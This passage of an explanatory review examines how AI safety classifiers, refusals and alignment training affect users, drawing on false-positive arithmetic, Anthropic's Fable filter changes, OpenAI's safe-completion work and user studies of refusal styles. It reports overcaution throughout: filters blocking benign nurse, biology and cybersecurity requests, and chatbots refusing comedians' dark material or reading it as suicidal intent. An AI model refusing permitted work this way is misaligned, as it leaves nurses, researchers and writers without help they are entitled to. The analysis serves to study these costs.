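| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 34% |

In the second row, someone with a harmless request has a 1-in-2,000 chance of being stopped, but about five of every six people who are stopped did nothing wrong. An operator can therefore accurately say that errors are rare even though most of the people who complain are right.

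The calculation also shows why the fallback matters. If most flagged requests are harmless, most people who receive the fallback should have had an ordinary answer. Sending their requests to Opus serves them much better than a fixed refusal, but it may also make a developer more willing to accept a high false-positive rate, since each mistake seems minor.

The nurse's question could be far more likely to be blocked than the average harmless request. Most requests have nothing to do with poisons or overdoses, and a filter will almost never flag a request for a recipe. If questions like hers made up about 0.2% of requests, a filter could block 20% of them and 0.01% of everything else, and its overall rate would be about 0.05%.

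### Changes after launch

Anthropic has since made Fable's filters more precise. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it on new examples. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

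Everyday questions about symptoms and lab results should now usually reach Fable, and healthcare workers should get more help from it with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, by then Opus 5. The nurse's question about which painkillers are dangerous in overdose could go to either model, because it is part of ordinary clinical work but also toxicology.

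Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, later described the 85% figure as the fall in flags on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine, not the fall in all biology fallbacks. If both descriptions are accurate and the classifier still catches dual-use research, nearly all the original fallbacks must have involved harmless questions, which would fit the base-rate calculation. Alternatively, Anthropic may have loosely described one result in two ways.

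The company reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of this drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. A filter that allows more will intervene less even if it is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, so the drop can't be attributed to better accuracy alone.

A test in the Fable 5.1 system card comes closer to measuring filter accuracy. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The requests came from real use, so the result is more relevant to ordinary work than a benchmark of alarming prompts, but it depends on which sessions the language model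 classified as defensive.

The model itself seems to contribute little to the problem. According to the same system card, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects in Anthropic's standard tests. Mythos has the same weights as Fable 5.1, so when Fable seems overcautious about a biology question, the classifiers are probably the cause.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights, so comparing their scores also gives a rough measure of how much the filter lowers performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests AI agents on programming tasks, Fable scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, and Mythos scored 60.9%. When Fable's classifiers intervened on a cybersecurity task, Opus 4.8 completed it.

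Switching models on a task can turn at most one success into a failure, so unless the 5.1-point gap is random variation, the classifiers intervened on at least 5.1% of tasks. The true share was probably higher, because Opus would have solved some of the affected tasks too. If Mythos could solve 60% of the affected tasks and Opus 30%, the classifiers would have intervened on 17% of all tasks. These scores measure only success at programming, so two systems with equal scores could still differ in the variety of their solutions.

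As of September, Anthropic's help page listed biology, distillation and frontier AI development as the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, the company charges users for requests in these categories that its classifiers block before the model produces any output. It doesn't charge for requests blocked at that point in other categories. Users can therefore be charged for a biology question that was blocked by mistake.

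Fable 5.2, released in November, kept strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it has expanded the programs through which organizations can apply to use Mythos for security or biomedical research. This restores the stronger model's answers for vetted professionals without loosening the filter for everyone, so the classifier would still screen requests from a nurse using the public app.

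### Training a model to give safer answers

OpenAI has tried to reduce the need for a yes-or-no decision about each request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes a way to train models on how safe and helpful their responses are. Earlier training taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. That works badly for dual-use requests, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one could help someone cause harm.

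The new training multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score to get the reward, so an unsafe answer gets a low reward however useful it is, as does a bare refusal, because it doesn't help. This removes the incentive that led the Qwen team's model to refuse almost everything. For the nurse, the highest reward might go to an answer that names the dangerous drugs, explains the warning signs and leaves out details useful only for self-harm. It could also go to a more general answer, if the safety scorer gave lower scores to answers that name the drugs.

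Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with the older refusal training on benign, dual-use and malicious prompts. In a controlled experiment, they trained versions of the same model with each method. They also compared two production models, o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5, which had safe-completion training. Safe-completion training improved safety, especially on dual-use prompts, made the remaining failures less severe, and made responses substantially more helpful overall.

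The controlled experiment is the better evidence that the training method caused these gains, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. The production comparison shows that the improvement also appeared in a deployed model.

The helpfulness results need careful interpretation because the graders scored only safe responses for helpfulness. Suppose a model answers half of a set of dual-use prompts in dangerous detail and refuses the rest. Only the refusals would count toward its average, so it would look very unhelpful despite its detailed answers. A model that gave a safe partial answer to every prompt would score much higher. That difference is an advantage if safety comes first, but the scores don't measure how much useful detail each model gives across all prompts.

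Safe-completion training is an alternative to selection because it changes the model's weights. It could widen the mix of response strategies by replacing some refusals with partial answers, which most participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred to refusals. But the safety and helpfulness scores don't measure variety, so a model that learned one good cautious answer and always gave it would score as well as one that learned several.

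## What narrowing costs users

Safety search and filtering can leave some users with a refusal or an evasive reply when they should have had an answer, and give others much the same answer as everyone else. People clearly dislike refusals, and they mind a vague answer much less than a blunt no. The evidence on similarity is weaker, though in one experiment writers produced slightly more similar essays when they used an aligned model. These studies look at refusals, alignment or AI help in general, and none compares people using the same model with and without safety search or filtering.

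### Five responses to the same question

Zheng and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of refusals, a user study with 480 people in the US. Each participant used four chatbots, one for each kind of safety concern: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Participants asked each chatbot two questions and rated every response on several seven-point scales, for a total of 3,840 responses.

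Participants picked topics from a list, then read a prepared question and a motive to adopt. For a question about lighting a fire without matches, the benign motive was a camping trip and the malicious one was destroying evidence of a crime. GPT-4o had written the responses in advance, in the same five styles the team used to test reward models. In one group, the chatbots fully answered the benign questions and declined the malicious ones, using a different style each time. In the other group, they did the reverse, so those participants experienced over-refusal, as the nurse might.

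The first row of the table gives the average score for a full answer. The other rows show how much each alternative raised or lowered it.

| Response | Helpful | Satisfying | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Would use again | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | −1.21 | +1.11 |
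| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | −2.98 | +2.85 |

Partial compliance did less than half as much damage as a direct refusal on every scale. Explaining the refusal or redirecting the user also reduced the damage, but by much less. If a chatbot won't tell a nurse which painkillers are dangerous, she would probably rather hear that some can damage the liver than that it can't help her.

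Participants also rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal. This is odd, because the team defined partial compliance as a deliberately vague answer with no mention that anything was left out. Only the explained refusal made it clear that the chatbot was withholding something. Someone who knows little about a subject could easily mistake a vague answer for a complete one, so high ratings for vague answers don't show that users lost little.

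### How much the motive mattered

Zheng and colleagues also ran a regression that separates benign from malicious motives and includes a term for whether the response suited the motive. In this design, the motive and response fully determine that term, so the regression can't assign a unique value to each coefficient. The totals for each combination of motive and response are still meaningful, and adding up the published coefficients gives these approximate scores out of seven.

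| Response | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Appropriateness, benign motive | Appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Response style affected satisfaction far more than motive did. With a benign motive, satisfaction was about four points lower for a direct refusal than for a full answer. Changing the motive never moved satisfaction by more than 0.7 points.

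Going by the totals, direct refusals, explained refusals and redirections all satisfied people with benign motives less than people with malicious ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals, but that conclusion relies on the individual terms rather than the totals. The benign and malicious scores for each type of response come from different groups of participants, so the gap could partly reflect the other responses each group saw.

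The motive had almost no effect on ratings of ethical appropriateness averaged over all responses. One reason may be that two opposite effects partly canceled out. In the table, a malicious motive lowered ratings of full answers a little and raised those of direct refusals by about a point. Even when the motive was malicious, participants did not prefer a refusal.

The best predictor of satisfaction was how well participants thought the response matched their expectations about what the chatbot should share. They answered both questions in the same survey, moments after reading the response, so the two answers may largely measure the same thing.

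Real users could react differently. The team couldn't check whether participants stayed in role, and each exchange ended after one response. GPT-4o may also have written better examples of some styles than of others. Many of the questions were mild, such as how vaccines work, and almost anyone would be annoyed by a refusal to explain that. The nurse's question sounds more alarming, so she might find a refusal easier to accept.

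### How chatbots usually decline

Few chatbots decline in the way participants found least objectionable. Zheng and colleagues gave nine models the queries and motives they had used to test reward models, then used GPT-4o to sort the responses into the five styles.

OLMo 2 was the most cautious, the GPT-4 models used direct refusals the most, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to redirect. When the motive was malicious, partial compliance was the least common way of declining, possibly in part because reward models score it low. GPT-4o may also have missed some cases of it, because a vague answer without any refusal wording looks much like a full one.

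All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer training methods, such as OpenAI's safe completions, reward safe partial answers, so current models may give them more often.

### Why satisfaction can't set safety policy

Participants with a malicious motive were also much happier with a full answer than with a direct refusal, and they rated the full answer as more ethically appropriate (about 5.8 versus 4.1). A developer who maximized only user satisfaction would comply with every request, including those from people who intended harm.

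This finding is less disturbing than it sounds, because the questions appeared neutral and the team screened every response to make sure it contained nothing harmful. Participants approved of harmless answers that someone might misuse, and the study didn't test how they would have rated instructions for a weapon.

Users can also be more satisfied with wrong answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 responses to general questions, some correct and some containing invented facts. Depending on the group, the system never, occasionally or often refused to answer.

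Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers fell in between, even though participants rated them as less accurate than correct ones. A confident but mistaken list of painkillers might please the nurse more than a refusal would, but it could do far more damage. Ratings like these are good evidence that refusals have a downside for users, but developers can't use them to determine whether refusing is worth it.

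Nahar and colleagues also found that explaining refusals made people more satisfied with them when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. This suggests that better wording won't help much when someone's work keeps setting off a filter, as with a toxicologist who gets the same fallback response several times a day.

Occasional refusals didn't make participants trust the system more. They rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused, though they could have taken the refusals as a sign that it answered only when it was sure. People with a strong need for definite answers were especially critical of systems that refused.

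The reason given for these refusals was missing or conflicting information. Users might react differently to a safety refusal because it can imply that they have bad intentions.

### Style and length

Several studies found that brief refusals without a reason are the worst kind. *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one on technical limitations and one on policy restrictions. Participants found brief, unexplained refusals more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, redirection also did better than a direct refusal, but people much preferred a partial answer.

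People in experiments like these have little stake in the answer, but Chatbot Arena voters compare responses to their own requests. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) found that the win rate of ethical refusals was 8% overall, with ties included, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer.

The votes also suggest that an ethical disclaimer puts people off a little, though much less than a refusal does. Answers with disclaimers won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, whereas two ordinary answers would each win roughly a third of the time. Across all opponents, answers with disclaimers won 38% of the time and ordinary answers won 36%, but some of the wins for answers with disclaimers were against refusals. A hedge that leaves out the substance may put people off more.

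After accounting for which models were competing, Pasch found that an increase of one standard deviation in the length of an ethical refusal was associated with a win rate about nine percentage points higher. An increase of one standard deviation in how closely the refusal's content matched the request was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Stock refusals tend to be short and to ignore the details of the request, so they score low on both measures. These are correlations, however, and longer refusals may also contain reasons or suggestions that people value for their own sake.

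Voters were somewhat more tolerant of refusals when the request looked dangerous. An automated moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Refusals won 11% of comparisons on those prompts and 7% on the rest, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Even when the tool flagged a prompt as a request for help with something illegal, refusals lost more than twice as often as they won. An unflagged prompt isn't always harmless, so the other 70% of refusals weren't necessarily mistakes.

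### What people do after a refusal

A user who gets a refusal in an ordinary chat has to rephrase the question, go elsewhere or give up, whereas a Chatbot Arena voter usually has another model's answer beside the refusal. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used two large public collections of chatbot conversations to estimate how often refusals lead people to stop.

Kireyev studied whether getting a refusal affects whether a user sends another message after the first response. People who get refusals tend to ask for different things than people who get answers, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. But language models are partly random, and the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared such conversations, where chance partly decides who gets the refusal, and adjusted statistically for the prompt's content and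 its score from a moderation tool.

The data covered 15 mostly older models, some in more than one group of conversations. Thirteen combinations of model and conversation group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and it shrank to 13.4 and then 9.8 points in two later releases.

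The adjustment made a big difference for some models. With Koala-13B, people who got a refusal were 21 points less likely to continue than people who didn't, but after adjustment the gap was only 3 points, and the true difference could be zero. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the response, so a raw comparison can overstate the refusal's effect.

Refusal length seemed to matter here too. For GPT-4 Turbo's November 2023 release, short refusals reduced the chance of another message from the user by 16.6 percentage points, and long ones reduced it by 9.6.

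Users may send another message without being satisfied, though. In one group of GPT-3.5 conversations, people seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Most of their follow-up messages either repeated the refused request or pushed it further. Conversely, if the nurse gets a complete list of dangerous painkillers, she may have nothing more to ask, and it would look as if a good answer had driven her away.

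The results also vary with who uses the model. In general traffic, a refusal from GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points, compared with 2.9 points in a sample weighted toward risky prompts. Many users of both sites were enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products.

Kireyev's method needs variety in a model's responses, which selection may remove. Llama-2-13B refused 68% of the risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that there were too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. A prompt filter poses a similar problem because it normally either blocks or allows the same wording every time. The systems that narrow responses most could therefore be the hardest to study with this method.

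### Scripted messages in mental health conversations

A refusal may hurt more when someone has turned to a chatbot for support. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes how chatbots switch to a scripted disclaimer or a crisis-line number when a conversation triggers their safety guardrails. The paper quotes users from earlier research who called such responses "limiting" and "arbitrary", or felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". It argues that ending a conversation abruptly can itself cause psychological harm and leave a distressed person without support.

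The quotations show that some people feel rejected, but not how many. They also leave out anyone who called the number and got help. A fair test would compare what happens to people after a scripted message and after a more personal one, and satisfaction would be only a small part of that.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) treats refusals in mental health support as experiences that develop over an interaction. This usefully corrects studies that show people one response at a time, because a short referral might seem reasonable on its own but cold after an hour of sympathetic conversation.

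Some sameness is desirable here, since everyone in the same country should get the same correct crisis number. But the rest of the message could still respond to what each person said.

### Comedians and the missing perspectives

Refusals and sameness can combine in creative work. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) held workshops in August 2023 and later that year with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion.

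The comedians rated the tools' creative support at 54.6 out of 100 on average, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. Several found the tools useful for a quick first draft or the structure of a scene. But most thought the jokes were poor, and one likened the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Six called it bland or generic.

Chatbots also refused to help many comedians with sexual material, dark humor or offensive jokes, all of which are common in comedy. One performer found that a chatbot treated dark material as a sign of suicidal intent and stopped helping. Others objected that the systems took over the writer's job of deciding what was acceptable. A comedian may need to see a joke that goes too far to find a version that works.

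The most serious complaint was about whose perspectives the systems would write from. One participant asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion. Another noted that the system would write a monologue from a white man's perspective. A third had to avoid terms such as "white supremacy", even though racism was the subject. The refusals were meant to protect minorities, but in these cases they made the tools less useful to minority users.

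The comedians' experience looks like the loss of coverage that Xu and colleagues found when they steered GPT-2 away from toxic text. It suggests that such a loss can matter to the people affected, but it doesn't show that a filter caused it. The participants blamed moderation, training data and instruction tuning, and as users they couldn't separate the effects of the three.

Mirowski and colleagues had expected complaints about bias, blandness, censorship and missing context, and their discussion questions covered those subjects, which may have encouraged the comedians to bring them up. On the other hand, the comedians had all chosen to use AI, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than most others in their profession. The models are also three years old, and newer ones may well handle the same requests better.

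### Essays that become more alike

A comedian can tell when a joke is bland, but it is much harder for one person to notice that thousands of others are getting similar suggestions. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) tested for this kind of similarity by comparing whole groups of essays.

In one study, researchers hired 38 experienced writers to produce short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay without AI, one with GPT-3 (a base model), and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The order and topics were random. When a writer asked for help, the system offered five possible continuations, and the writer could edit one or ignore them all. This gave 300 essays, 100 for each condition.

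Padmakumar and He used another model to summarize each essay as a list of key points. They measured how similar the key points were across essays on the same topic, and what share of all words, phrases and key points were distinct.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between essays' key points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct words | 11.9% | 11.6% | 11.5% |
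| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Distinct key points, stricter matching | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct key points, looser matching | 54.3% | 51.4% | 49.4% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were about 8% more similar to one another than essays written without AI. This difference was statistically significant, but the smaller one for GPT-3 was not. The choice of individual words hardly changed, so a simple vocabulary count would have missed most of the effect.

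The measured loss depends on how strictly two points are judged to be the same. The share of key points that repeated another one doubled from about 6% to 12% under the stricter rule, but rose only from 46% to 51% under the looser one.

The extra similarity came mainly from the text that InstructGPT contributed. The parts that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. Both models wrote about a third of each essay, so the difference between them came from InstructGPT's less varied suggestions rather than from how much help people took.

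Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they requested from either model, so they evidently didn't find the narrower model less useful. Each of them also saw only their own essays. Users notice a refusal at once, but sameness mainly harms readers and public debate, so individual users have little reason to complain. Satisfaction surveys and usage logs are therefore poor tools for detecting sameness.

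The effect could be larger when people let a chatbot do all the writing. In this experiment, the models typically supplied about 40% of an essay's key points, and the writers' own ideas made the essays more varied. If we pick one key point at random from each of two such essays, the chance that the model supplied both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the model had written both essays in full, the chance would be 100%.

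The experiment shows what can happen when writers use an aligned model instead of a base model. It did not directly test safety selection, since none of the topics was sensitive and neither condition added a search guided by a harm scorer. InstructGPT's training also covered much more than avoiding harm. Researchers could adapt the design quite easily by giving both groups the same aligned model, adding safety-guided search for one of them, and choosing topics such as drug policy or assisted dying. If the search favored cautious arguments, that group's essays should become more alike, even if every writer was happy with the help.
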